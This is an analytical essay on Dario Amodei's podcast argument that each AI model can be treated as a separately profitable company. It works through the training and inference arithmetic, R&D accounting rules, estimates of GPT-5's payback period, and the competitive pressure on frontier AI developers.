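# Dario Amodei on the Cheeky Pint podcast: each AI model as a company

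## What did Amodei say on Cheeky Pint?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. On 6 August 2025 he appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast in which John Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe, interviews founders and business leaders. They spent about four minutes of the conversation, which ran over an hour, discussing why AI companies keep spending more on new models while their losses grow. Amodei said that a company's yearly accounts combine what its current model earns with what its next model costs. If each model is counted as a separate company, he argued, each can be profitable even while the losses of the firm that built it grow.

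Amodei trained in physics and computational neuroscience, then worked at Baidu, Google Brain and OpenAI, where he led the project that produced GPT-3. *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025) describes how Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic. The company earns most of its revenue from businesses that build Claude into their own products. By the summer of 2025 it had raised nearly $20 billion, and Kantrowitz put its expected loss for the year at about $3 billion.

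### The terms

Training is the computation that produces a model, and the developer pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and its cost grows with use. Both need compute, the industry's word for chips and data-centre capacity. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, but a successor soon overtakes it.

Developers keep paying for larger training runs because models improve predictably as compute, data and model size go up, a pattern researchers call the scaling laws. Amodei's early experiments at Baidu contributed to the finding. Kantrowitz notes that these laws are "really more of an observation", and nothing guarantees that they will hold at the next size up. Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that there was a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years.

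Collison mentioned reports that Anthropic had passed $4 billion in "ARR", which here means run-rate revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. This differs from recognised revenue, which is what a company books in a period under accounting rules. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes a more exact formula for Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got from an unnamed source. Anthropic reportedly takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income.

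In a fast-growing company, annualised revenue is much higher than the revenue actually booked. If the pace climbs from $1 billion to $4 billion a year between January and the end of June, the company books less than $2 billion in those six months. OODA Loop's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* wrongly called the annualised figure "yearly revenue". Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) had made the distinction, warning that OpenAI's projection of more than $12 billion in total revenue for 2025 was a different measure from Anthropic's annualised figure.

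Anthropic's run-rate revenue was growing very fast. Kantrowitz gives $1.4 billion for March 2025, $3 billion for May and nearly $4.5 billion for July. Anthropic (2025) reported over $5 billion by August, which fits the "~$5 billion in ARR" on Cheeky Pint's episode page, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*.

### The exchange

Collison began by saying that a developer puts a lot of money into training and gets an asset that loses value fairly fast, though perhaps with "a long tail of usefulness". People outside the industry, he said, mostly see capital expenditure that grows every year. He asked how the spending pays back.

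Amodei replied that there were two ways to describe what was happening, and gave the example of a developer whose every model costs ten times as much to train as the last and brings in twice its training cost the following year. Viewed conventionally, the developer loses more money each year, even though every model that has had its year of sales has made a profit. If each model is treated as a company, the developer is collecting the returns from one company while founding another that is much more expensive. Amodei likened this to venture capital, where a start-up spends first and earns later, except that here the cycle repeats inside the same firm. He said the cycle ends either when models can't get any larger or when they stop getting better, and in the second case the industry might have to write off one round of spending.

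Partway through, Amodei said there was "some cost to inference" but asked Collison to assume, "in this cartoonish cartoon example", that the model still made a profit. That is a big assumption, because inference is the main direct cost of serving customers and a model's profit depends heavily on it. The example takes the single model's profitability as given and shows how a company's overall losses could hide it.

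Collison then said that models are a bit like aircraft engines because they come in separate generations, whereas cloud companies add data centres more or less continuously. Amodei suggested comparisons with the F-16 fighter and then with a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if the first works, then a hundred. He admitted that the drug market "does not work like that numerically, but it is as if it did".

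This led Collison to bring up the payback period, a measure he knew from selling software, which is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. He said a business that recovers the cost of winning a customer in nine months will "do that all day long", then suggested to Amodei that the paybacks on models were "nine months, twelve months". Amodei replied, "I don't want to make any specific claims", and said only that, qualitatively, "model by model, it looks very viable".

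The payback range of nine to twelve months is Collison's guess, not Anthropic's figure, and he didn't explain how he got it. It doesn't follow from Amodei's example either. A model that earns twice its training cost over a year of steady sales repays that cost in six months if it costs nothing to run. Payback would take nine months if inference used up a third of the revenue, and twelve months if it used up half, but neither man mentioned such shares.

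When Collison suggested that ever-growing capital spending was masking the quality of the underlying model businesses, Amodei said yes three times. He was endorsing a view of how the industry works, not just doing arithmetic. But Collison had asked about models "in the industry", and Amodei gave no cost, revenue or margin for any Claude model, so a sceptic in August 2025 had nothing in the interview to check.

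Some readers took the passage as a way of looking at the accounts. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach calls it "a different perspective" from that of conventional accounting. Others, such as Dwarkesh Patel, took it as a finding. Interviewing Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel told him he was right that in the current world, "if you treat each individual model as a company, it's profitable". On Cheeky Pint, Amodei had said this of the model "in this example".

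### Earlier and later versions

Amodei had made the same argument a week earlier, in a Big Technology interview that premiered on 30 July 2025. The forum post *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) dates his conversation with Collison to 6 August. The Big Technology host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked when Anthropic would become profitable, given a loss of perhaps $3 billion that year. Amodei answered with the same hypothetical developer and dollar amounts, but his disclaimers were blunter. He said the numbers were "not exact or even close" for Anthropic, and afterwards repeated that he was not claiming them for the company.

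Before giving Kantrowitz the example, Amodei said that running the model was "already fairly profitable" for every dollar it brought in, that salaries and buildings were a fairly small expense, and that the big cost was training the next model. He was answering a question about Anthropic's own loss, so these remarks come closer to describing the company than anything in the Cheeky Pint passage, though he gave no margin. He also argued that a developer that stopped investing in new models would "probably" have a viable business with its existing ones, a claim he did not repeat to Collison.

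Amodei made parts of this argument in August 2024, when he discussed the economics of AI with the economist Noah Smith and his co-host Erik Torenberg in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024). According to a machine-made summary by Video Highlight, he compared models to heavy industry, with a fixed cost to spread over everything sold and a further cost for each unit. He also said, according to the summary, that most of the cost of large models came from inference rather than training. The summary does not include the example of each model as a company.

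If the summary is accurate, that remark raises a problem for the later example. It doesn't necessarily contradict what he told Kantrowitz, because a company's yearly spending includes the cost of a far larger successor, while one model's lifetime costs do not. But a model loses money if it earns only twice its training cost and costs more to run than to train. Whether the model in the example makes money therefore depends on the assumption about inference that Amodei asked Collison to grant.

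Amodei had a reason to expect inference costs to stay manageable. In an earlier interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he explained that model size and the amount of data each need to grow only with the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute thus means a model about ten times larger, and faster hardware offsets part of the extra cost of running it. This argument concerns the cost of each answer, but the total cost also depends on how many answers customers request.

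By the time of the Patel interview, Amodei had added the cost of inference to the example. A model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, which leaves a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the developer spends $10 billion on the next model. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money", he said. Revenue is now four times the training cost instead of twice, so the model still makes a profit after the inference cost he had earlier dismissed. He again called the numbers stylised and said he did not want to give information about Anthropic.

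### Why a costlier model should earn more

In every version, each new model costs about ten times as much as the last. For the pattern to repeat, each must also earn about ten times as much. The scaling laws do not guarantee this, because they relate spending to capability, not to what customers will pay.

Collison had raised this point earlier, when he asked what the business equivalent of the scaling laws was. Amodei described "some transfer curve for revenue". In his example, a developer spends ten times more on training, and the model improves from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student. The developer then asks a pharmaceutical company how much more the better model is worth. Collison guessed more than ten times; Amodei said customers often put it at about ten. He named no customer or contract. On Big Technology, he told the same story openly as a thought experiment,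 in which Pfizer "might pay 10 times more". He added there that perhaps 1% of consumers would care about such an improvement in biochemistry, so the premise is much stronger for a company that sells to businesses than for one that depends on a consumer chatbot.

Amodei explained the curve with power laws, distributions that have a few very large cases and a long tail of small ones. He said that as training grows, a model picks up a longer tail of correlations in language and in the world, and that researchers think this produces the scaling laws. He saw a similar shape in company hierarchies and said "it almost feels like you're climbing that power law distribution of value". He seems to mean that a more capable model can do work higher up the organisation chart, where there are fewer people and each person's work is worth more. He offered no measurements of this. He first said there "must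 be" such a structure, then changed this to "or we're seeing empirically so far".

By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, a forecast some investors had dismissed as crazy, and then to $1 billion in 2024. Halfway through 2025 it was well past $4 billion. Growth from $1 billion to $4 billion covers about 60% of the distance to $10 billion on a logarithmic scale, so the company was slightly ahead of the pace for another tenfold year. Amodei said that growth might level off, or that AI businesses might be the biggest in the world in two or three years, and "you kind of don't know".

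The observed growth is weak evidence for the transfer curve. Amodei did not compare the revenue with what each Claude model had cost to train, so we cannot tell from the figures whether ten times the spending produced ten times the sales. He also offered a competing explanation. He told Collison that most companies use far less AI than they could because large organisations are slow to change, and that coding grew fastest because programmers adopt new tools quickly. He felt that business use "could be 100 times bigger than it is" even with the models of the day. If so, a good part of the tenfold growth could have come from more customers taking up AI, and revenue could have kept rising for some time without a costlier model.

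## How does the arithmetic of "each model as a company" work?

In Amodei's example, a developer trains one model a year and sells it throughout the following year. It has no other costs. The company view adds up what happens in each calendar year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | none | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of training the next model | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
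| Company's result | −$100 million | −$800 million | −$8 billion |

The per-model view sets each training bill against the revenue that the same model earns a year later:

| Model trained in | Training cost | Revenue the next year | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | $200 million | +$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | not yet known | not yet known |

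Both views give the same total, a loss of $8.9 billion over three years. The two models that have reached customers made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, and the third has cost $10 billion and earned nothing. The only difference is that the company view counts that $10 billion as a loss straight away, while the per-model view leaves it out until the model has had its year of sales.

Amodei had already given the same three training costs at the Council on Foreign Relations, when he spoke about early scaling research. He said he and his colleagues had expected the trends to continue at those costs, and that the industry was now approaching them. The revenue figures have no comparable basis. He gave Collison no reason why a model should earn twice its training cost rather than, say, 1.2 times.

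### The general case

Suppose a model costs C to train. Over the next year it brings in m times C, and the developer keeps a share k of that revenue after paying for inference, so k is the gross margin. Each new model costs g times as much as the last. The model's result is

(km − 1)C

and the company's result in the same year, when it is also paying for the successor, is

(km − g)C.

Amodei's example has m = 2 and g = 10, with k at 100% because he set inference costs aside. After inference costs, a model returns km dollars for each dollar spent on training it. Whenever km is between 1 and g, each model is profitable but the company loses money. With g at 10, a model could return nine times its training cost and the company would still report a loss.

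The company's losses therefore say very little about the models, in either direction. Here is the year in which the $1 billion model is on sale, with m at 2 and various gross margins:

| Gross margin (k) | Revenue kept after inference | Model's result | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | +$1 billion | −$8 billion |
| 75% | $1.5 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$8.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | zero | −$9 billion |
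| 30% | $0.6 billion | −$0.4 billion | −$9.4 billion |

The model breaks even only if k is at least 50%, and at 30% it recovers 60% of its cost. Yet the company's loss is nearly the same in the best and worst rows. An outsider who knew only that the developer had lost about $9 billion could not tell whether its models were good businesses, so analysts have tried to measure margins directly.

In the version Amodei gave Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, m = 4 and k = 75%, so km is 3 and the company loses $7 billion. He also said there that the compute the industry builds each year goes up roughly threefold. If training costs grew at that pace instead of tenfold, g would be 3 and this developer would break even every year. The large losses in the example therefore come mostly from the assumed tenfold growth.

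For m to stay at 2, revenue has to rise tenfold along with costs. Dubach understates this when he writes that customers must value each improvement enough "to double revenue". If revenue only doubled from one model to the next, the $1 billion model would bring in $400 million and lose $600 million before any inference. Dubach's worry that freely available models will catch up within six months is better founded. If sales are spread evenly over the year but stop halfway through, m drops from 2 to 1, and the model repays its training cost with nothing left for inference.

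Even C can be counted in more than one way, because a developer pays for experiments, failed attempts and researchers' salaries as well as the final training run. The research group Epoch AI compared the cost of final training runs with that of all research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If the final run costs $1 billion and the research behind it another $1 billion, a model that brings in $2 billion has a multiple of 2 when C covers only the final run, but 1 when it also includes the research. Amodei didn't tell Collison which costs he was counting.

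### If training costs level off

In the better of Amodei's two endings, models reach a size that nobody can exceed. Suppose a model of that size costs $10 billion and brings in $20 billion in revenue. The developer spends another $10 billion on a replacement of the same size and is left with $10 billion a year. With g equal to 1, the two formulas become the same, so the company's annual profit equals the profit on each model. One year of that profit would cover the $8.9 billion the company had lost so far.

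Inference costs matter as much here as before. The annual profit falls to $5 billion if they are a quarter of revenue, and to zero if they are half, however long the developer carries on.

Amodei expects a ceiling because the economy can't keep up. He told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20% a year, far slower than compute is growing, and that "at some point you run out of money in the economy". Developers would keep improving their algorithms, but each model would cost roughly as much to train as the one before.

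Patel doubted that the profits would last. He said a developer that stopped training new models would make money for two months and then lose its margins, because customers pay for the best model available. On that view, training a successor is a cost of staying in business. The levelling-off case already includes this cost, since the developer still spends $10 billion on a new model every year. But Patel also argued that a developer can charge only as much as its lead over the alternatives allows, so if progress slows and rivals catch up, m falls.

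Amodei answered with the Cournot equilibrium from economics, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce, given what the others produce, and the price settles above the cost of one more unit. He expected high entry costs to limit the industry to three or perhaps four AI developers, as in cloud computing, and he expected their models to differ from one another more than cloud services do. He thought margins would be "not astronomical", but not zero.

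A margin above zero covers the cost of answering customers, but the developer must also pay for a new model every year. In Amodei's example, that takes a margin of 50%. The Cournot argument alone doesn't establish whether competition among three or four firms would leave a margin that high.

### If the last model disappoints

In the other ending, models stop improving, and the developer has already paid for one that customers won't buy at the price the developer needs to charge. Say the $10 billion model earns only $2 billion, as much as its predecessor. It loses $8 billion. The earlier two made $1.1 billion, so the three together lose $6.9 billion. Ignoring inference, the last model has to earn $8.9 billion for the three to break even. If inference takes half of all revenue, the first two models made no profit and the last has to earn the full $20 billion.

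A longer record of success would hardly help. If each model costs ten times as much as the one before and returns double its cost, the combined profits of all the earlier models come to at most a ninth of the newest model's cost. The newest model must still bring back about 89% of its cost for the developer to break even overall. In general, earlier profits cover at most (km − 1)/(g − 1) of the newest model's cost, so they protect the developer less when spending grows faster. If costs only tripled each time, earlier profits would cover up to half.

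Amodei told Collison that the only relevant questions were how large the industry would be at equilibrium and "is there ever an overshoot?" The arithmetic supports him on this, since a sceptic can accept that every model so far has made money and still expect the series as a whole to lose money.

He said that after the write-off, "the business returns to whatever scale it was at". In the example, the developer would go back to building $1 billion models that earn $2 billion each. At a profit of $1 billion a year, it would need almost seven years to make up the $6.9 billion, if its investors and lenders waited that long.

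In the February interview, Amodei explained how a developer could get into this position without any failure in its research. Developers have to buy data-centre capacity before they know how much customers will want. In his toy numbers, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half the compute serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and half goes to training, so the developer makes a $50 billion profit. If customers want less than expected, the spare capacity goes to research but the bill stays the same. The profit disappears once revenue falls by a third, to $100 billion. If customers want more, serving them takes compute away from research and profits rise. Amodei concluded that developers in this industry make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it.

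In this version, the developer makes money as long as the share of compute it uses for training is smaller than its gross margin. In the toy numbers, the margin is two thirds and the training share is half. If revenue falls to $100 billion, the training share rises to two thirds, and the developer breaks even. Losses here come from a wrong guess about demand, whereas in the explanation Amodei gave Collison, the company loses money because it chose to train a much more expensive successor.

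Amodei uses "country of geniuses in a data center" to mean AI that can do the work of a great many experts. If a developer buys compute expecting this to arrive in mid-2027 and it arrives in mid-2028 instead, he said, "you go bankrupt". Fortune (2026) reported this risk as his reason for spending more cautiously than the big cloud companies, although he also told Patel that Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest players.

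### Start-ups, drugs and fighter jets

Amodei's comparison with venture capital is right about timing, since early losses don't mean that a start-up or a model has failed. But venture investors spread their money over many start-ups, and when one collapses they lose only their stake in it. Models trained by the same developer share the same funds, so if the 2025 model fails, the loss uses up the profits of the 2023 and 2024 models and then the investors' capital.

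The comparison to a drug company reflects the escalation in spending, because each round of success pays for a larger round of research. Drugs also resemble models in that the research costs far more than producing another dose. But a company developing a hundred drugs can cover many failures with a few successes, while a $10 billion model is much closer to a single bet. Critics of the comparison have also pointed out that a model lacks a drug's patent protection.

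The fighter jet analogy works for treating each model generation separately. An F-16 programme has a large development bill and then a long run of sales, so it makes sense to ask whether that programme paid off. But the F-16 has sold for decades, while the model in the example has one year of sales.

Company accounts mostly don't allow a separate profit and loss account for each model, although all three comparisons make that seem natural, as Collison concluded on Cheeky Pint.

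### Why the accounts charge training at once

Under the matching principle, accountants try to charge a cost in the same period as the revenue it produces. For research, this would mean recording the spending as an asset (capitalising it) and charging it off gradually as the product sells. Amodei's per-model view does much the same. But research is hard to tie to particular products, according to O'Reilly's *Research and Development Costs*, because some of it is basic research, some leads to failures, and some turns out useful in ways nobody foresaw. In 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, therefore required companies to charge most research and development in the year they pay for it. It considered the future benefits of any one project too uncertain to count as an asset.

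A developer that owns chips it can use again, however, records them as an asset and spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, even if it uses them only for research. A model trained on those chips usually doesn't appear on the balance sheet.

Software rules let developers capitalise a little more of their costs. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains that AI gets no special treatment, so the first step is to decide which kind of software a model is. A model that customers can use only through the developer's servers counts as "internal-use" software. The developer expenses its costs immediately until management has committed the money and the project will probably be completed and work as intended. From then until testing is substantially finished, it capitalises the direct costs, which can include compute dedicated to the project but not a share of a general-purpose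 cluster. For software that customers license and run themselves, the developer must establish "technological feasibility" before it can capitalise costs, and some companies reach that point so late that there is little left to capitalise.

The FASB tightened the internal-use rule in September 2025, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. Prince and Orrell (2025), in *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance*, quote the new test, under which a company may not capitalise software with "novel, unique, or unproven functions or features" until coding and testing have resolved the uncertainty about them. Frontier models seem to fit this description well, because a developer finds out what a new model can do by training it, and by then it has spent most of the money. Scaling laws predict general performance better than they predict any particular function, so they may not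 resolve this uncertainty even for someone who trusts them.

Anthropic's prospectus lists compute and infrastructure among the period's expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Suppose the rules did let Amodei's developer treat each model as an asset and charge its full cost in the year it sells. Suppose also that the $10 billion model disappoints in 2026, earning $2 billion, and that the developer goes back to training a $1 billion model. The reported results would be:

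| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training charged at once | −$100 million | −$800 million | −$8 billion | +$1 billion |
| Training treated as an asset | zero | +$100 million | +$1 billion | −$8 billion |

The developer's bank balance changes by the amounts in the top row under either accounting method. Under the existing rules, its worst year is 2025, before anyone knows whether the big model will sell, and it reports a profit in the year the model flops. If models are treated as assets, its profits grow tenfold up to 2025 and are followed by an unexpected loss. Investors would see more clearly how the earlier models had sold but would get much less warning about the big one.

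Companies can't choose whichever treatment is more flattering, because capitalising a cost is a judgement under the accounting standards, according to a column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026). The column also notes that capitalising affects EBITDA, a popular measure of profit that leaves out interest, taxes and the gradual charging-off of assets. A capitalised training cost would therefore never reduce EBITDA. In Amodei's example, the developer has no other costs, so its EBITDA would equal its revenue every year, including the year of the $8 billion loss.

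## Do single models earn back what they cost?

Company accounts don't show the results of individual models, so outsiders have to estimate a model's profit and loss to check Amodei's claim. Epoch AI made the fullest attempt, with the newsletter Exponential View. They chose OpenAI because they had more financial data on it than on any other developer. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) concluded in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that GPT-5 had probably not earned back its development cost by the time OpenAI replaced it.

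### GPT-5's four months

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The company doesn't publish sales by model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything it sold between those dates, including access to older models. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. That gives roughly $6 billion for the period.

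Press reports put OpenAI's margin on inference compute at 33% for 2025. Assuming that compute costs rose in proportion to revenue, the researchers estimated that inference cost about $4 billion. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a gross margin near 30%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 45%. Staff, marketing, offices and lawyers cost roughly as much as that gross profit. The operating margin before research was about −5%, with an interval from −30% to 10%. These figures exclude a deal under which OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would cost another $1.2 billion.

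They put the cost of developing GPT-5 at about $5 billion, which was all of OpenAI's research spending between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 therefore earned about 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar of research. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, it would take about ten months to recover the cost.

Ten months is within Collison's guess of nine to twelve. A software company is happy with a nine-month payback because the customer often keeps paying for years, but GPT-5 was the flagship for only four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

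The figures above come from a March 2026 revision. After hearing from people familiar with the matter, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs, which lowers the gross margin. They also removed free users' compute from sales and marketing costs, which partly offsets the effect on the operating margin.

Free users account for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference, which greatly reduces gross profit. If only paying customers' inference counted, gross profit would be $3.6 to $4 billion and payback would take between five and six months, which is much faster but still longer than GPT-5 lasted. This calculation is generous because it leaves out the cost of the free product, which is OpenAI's main form of advertising.

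The researchers also considered a longer product life by counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same product. That brings gross profit to about $4 billion after GPT-5.2's first three months. But they assume GPT-5.2 took at least two more months of research, which pushes the development cost above $7 billion. They thought three more months of sales might close the gap, but at February's rate of $700 million a month, it would take more than four.

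In June 2026 the writer Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which allow a check on some of these guesses. His *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion and research costs of $19.18 billion. The Financial Times confirmed the numbers with its own sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). In Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, the journalist Garrison Lovely calculated a gross margin of 43%, near the top of Epoch's interval. But research cost about $4 billion more than Epoch had assumed for the year.

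The two errors nearly cancel out, so payback still takes about ten months. A 43% margin raises GPT-5's gross profit to about $2.6 billion, and the higher research bill raises its cost to about $6.7 billion.

The 43% may overstate OpenAI's profitability, since the published figures don't show where the company records the cost of inference for free users. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's reported marketing costs for early 2025 included some of it. A reader's comment on Obsolete quotes The Information as reporting that OpenAI counts it as a cost of revenue, while Anthropic lists it separately. If that is right, the two companies' gross margins aren't directly comparable.

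### Which costs belong to a model?

All these payback periods depend on the decision to start counting in April. Sevilla and colleagues call their calculation illustrative and say there is "no conceptually clean way" to assign a share of research to GPT-5. OpenAI had learned from earlier reasoning models such as o1, some of its experiments failed, and part of that spring's work went into models it released later.

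A much narrower definition of cost would count only the final training run, which produces the version customers use. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on things like smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released.

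These shares are rough. For the OpenAI figure, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 was trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, and relied on investor documents in which the last quarter of the year was still a projection. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model that might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Still, the final runs would be a minority at all three companies even if the true shares were twice as high.

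Applying OpenAI's 2024 share to GPT-5 shows how much the definition matters. Epoch estimated OpenAI's 2025 research compute at $8.3 billion, of which about $2.9 billion would fall in the four months before GPT-5's launch. The table uses the original estimate of $0.5 billion in monthly gross profit.

| Costs charged to GPT-5 | Amount | Payback period |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run only, at a tenth of research compute | $0.3 billion | under 1 month |
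| All research compute in the four months before launch | $2.9 billion | about 6 months |
| All research spending in those months, with salaries and data | $5 billion | about 10 months |

Counting only the narrowest set of costs, GPT-5 earned back what it cost within weeks. If Amodei defines a model's cost this way, the best-studied case supports him. But under this definition, about nine-tenths of the research compute isn't charged to any model, although OpenAI had to pay for it. However a developer divides up its research, the costs charged to all its models should add up to what it spent.

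Counting only final runs can also get the trend wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Counting only the final runs would show costs per model falling while the company's research spending rose.

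The broad definition charges GPT-5 for some research that will benefit later models, but it also leaves out earlier OpenAI research that benefited GPT-5. If half of each four months' research benefits the next model, GPT-5 passes on $2.5 billion of its cost and takes on about $1.9 billion from its predecessor, assuming research spending grows 2.3-fold a year. That lowers its cost to $4.4 billion and its payback period to about nine months. For the payback period to fall to four months, GPT-5 would have to pass on far more cost than it takes on.

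Salaries are even harder. OpenAI granted its staff $6 billion in stock in 2025, and outsiders don't know what share of them worked on research. Sevilla and colleagues assumed 60%, simply because about that share of compute went to research.

Revenue is also hard to assign to a single model, though this gets less attention. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT for GPT-4o and was still paying in October 2025 counts as a GPT-5 customer. A model that loses money may still keep customers from leaving until a better one arrives, and it can help the developer raise money. For this reason, the Epoch researchers aren't alarmed by GPT-5's loss. A separate profit and loss account for GPT-5 would leave out these benefits.

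The result also doesn't carry over easily to Anthropic. The researchers thought other developers were "plausibly in a similar boat", partly because Anthropic had projected a gross margin of around 40%. But payback also depends on research spending and on how long a model sells, and Anthropic has far fewer free users than ChatGPT. GPT-5 is still good evidence against the idea that every frontier model easily earns back its full cost.

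### Can customers simply switch?

*Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?* (2025), written by a venture investor for Foundamental, accepts half of Amodei's argument. It compares a model to a building project, which has a beginning and an end, and argues that a company that runs projects should know which ones make money.

The disagreement is about what happens after launch. A successful drug company gets 10 to 20 years of protection from direct competitors. If Anthropic spends $1 billion on a breakthrough, Foundamental expects OpenAI or Google to have something comparable within six months, and customers can then switch with almost no trouble. The firm says it designed its own AI systems so it could change suppliers quickly. It compares developers to airlines, which buy expensive equipment that loses value and sell similar services to people who compare prices. Airlines at least have some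 protection from competitors because they control hub airports.

Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, worries more about open models, which anyone can download and run, because they offer similar abilities for much less. Dubach's example is the open model Qwen 3.5-35B, which matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), compared with $3.00 for Claude. This is evidence of cheap competition, but Anthropic could hardly charge thirty times as much if customers thought the two models were interchangeable.

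*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay from May 2026, estimates that open models take 6 to 12 months to catch up. Its author thinks this is probably too short for a model to pay for itself, based on rough modelling that the essay doesn't include. But the estimated ten-month payback for GPT-5 falls within that range, so a few months either way could decide whether such a model makes money.

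Some evidence suggests that customers do switch. In July 2024 the coding company Cursor replaced OpenAI's models with Claude as its default, even though OpenAI had funded it, according to a report quoted in Zitron's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic gained both times, but it could lose customers the same way. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". That is one executive's opinion, and the article's excerpted customer figures are favourable to Anthropic.

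On Cheeky Pint, Amodei answered the commodity argument with a comparison to cloud computing, much as he later did with Patel. At the time, he expected three to six frontier developers and thought the list was already close to final. He joked that sitting in a room with ten people doesn't make him a commodity. Collison recalled that pundits had dismissed cloud computing as a commodity until Amazon published separate figures for its cloud business in 2015.

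They also discussed the lack of patents. Amodei conceded that simple ideas soon spread or other people discover them independently. But he thought a growing share of a developer's advantage came from engineering know-how, which many people hold collectively and which is harder to leak.

I don't think that these replies meet the objection about time, because they mostly concern price.

Customers who prefer Claude to its rivals will still move to the next Claude when it comes out, so their loyalty protects Anthropic's revenue but doesn't keep any one model earning for longer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but expects switching costs to last because large customers have built the coding tool Claude Code deep into the way they produce and check software. If this is right, Anthropic is a sounder business than its critics allow,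 and looking at single models is a poor way to measure it.

### Is training ever finished?

Like Patel, Zitron regards training as a cost of staying in business, but in *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* he also argues that it should be subtracted when calculating gross margin, along with the cost of serving customers. He quotes Amodei's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if you never train another model, you won't "have any demand because you'll fall behind".

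He also quotes a version of the example that Amodei gave the Financial Times at the end of 2024, in which a $100 million model brought in $300 million. Later versions have the model bringing in two and four times its cost. The same invented model therefore has three different returns, which is a good reason not to read anything into them.

Zitron is right that a developer has to keep replacing its models. But if all research counts as a cost of serving today's customers, that cost also includes making the next model bigger than the last. OpenAI's $19.18 billion for 2025 includes both replacement and expansion. How much of the expansion is optional depends on competitors. If they all train models ten times larger, a developer that replaces its own with one of the same size will lose customers.

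His prediction that Anthropic's costs would always exceed its revenue looks wrong so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus shows a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

Zitron had also claimed for years that AI developers lose money even on paying customers. Lovely's article in Obsolete explains that this matters because growth can eventually cover the cost of training only if customers pay more than they cost to serve. Otherwise, growth makes a developer run out of money faster. In November 2025 Zitron said that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue. The accounts he later obtained show a cost of revenue of 57 cents for each dollar OpenAI brought in. They also contradict an allegation Dubach repeated, that OpenAI spent about $5 to deliver each dollar's worth of product.

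Lovely has the better argument, at least for OpenAI's customers on average. He doesn't claim that OpenAI's business is sustainable, and the same accounts give reasons to doubt that it is. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, slightly more than its gross profit of $5.57 billion. Readers of Obsolete pointed out that a company can get into serious trouble by focusing on its gross margin and ignoring what it pays to attract customers.

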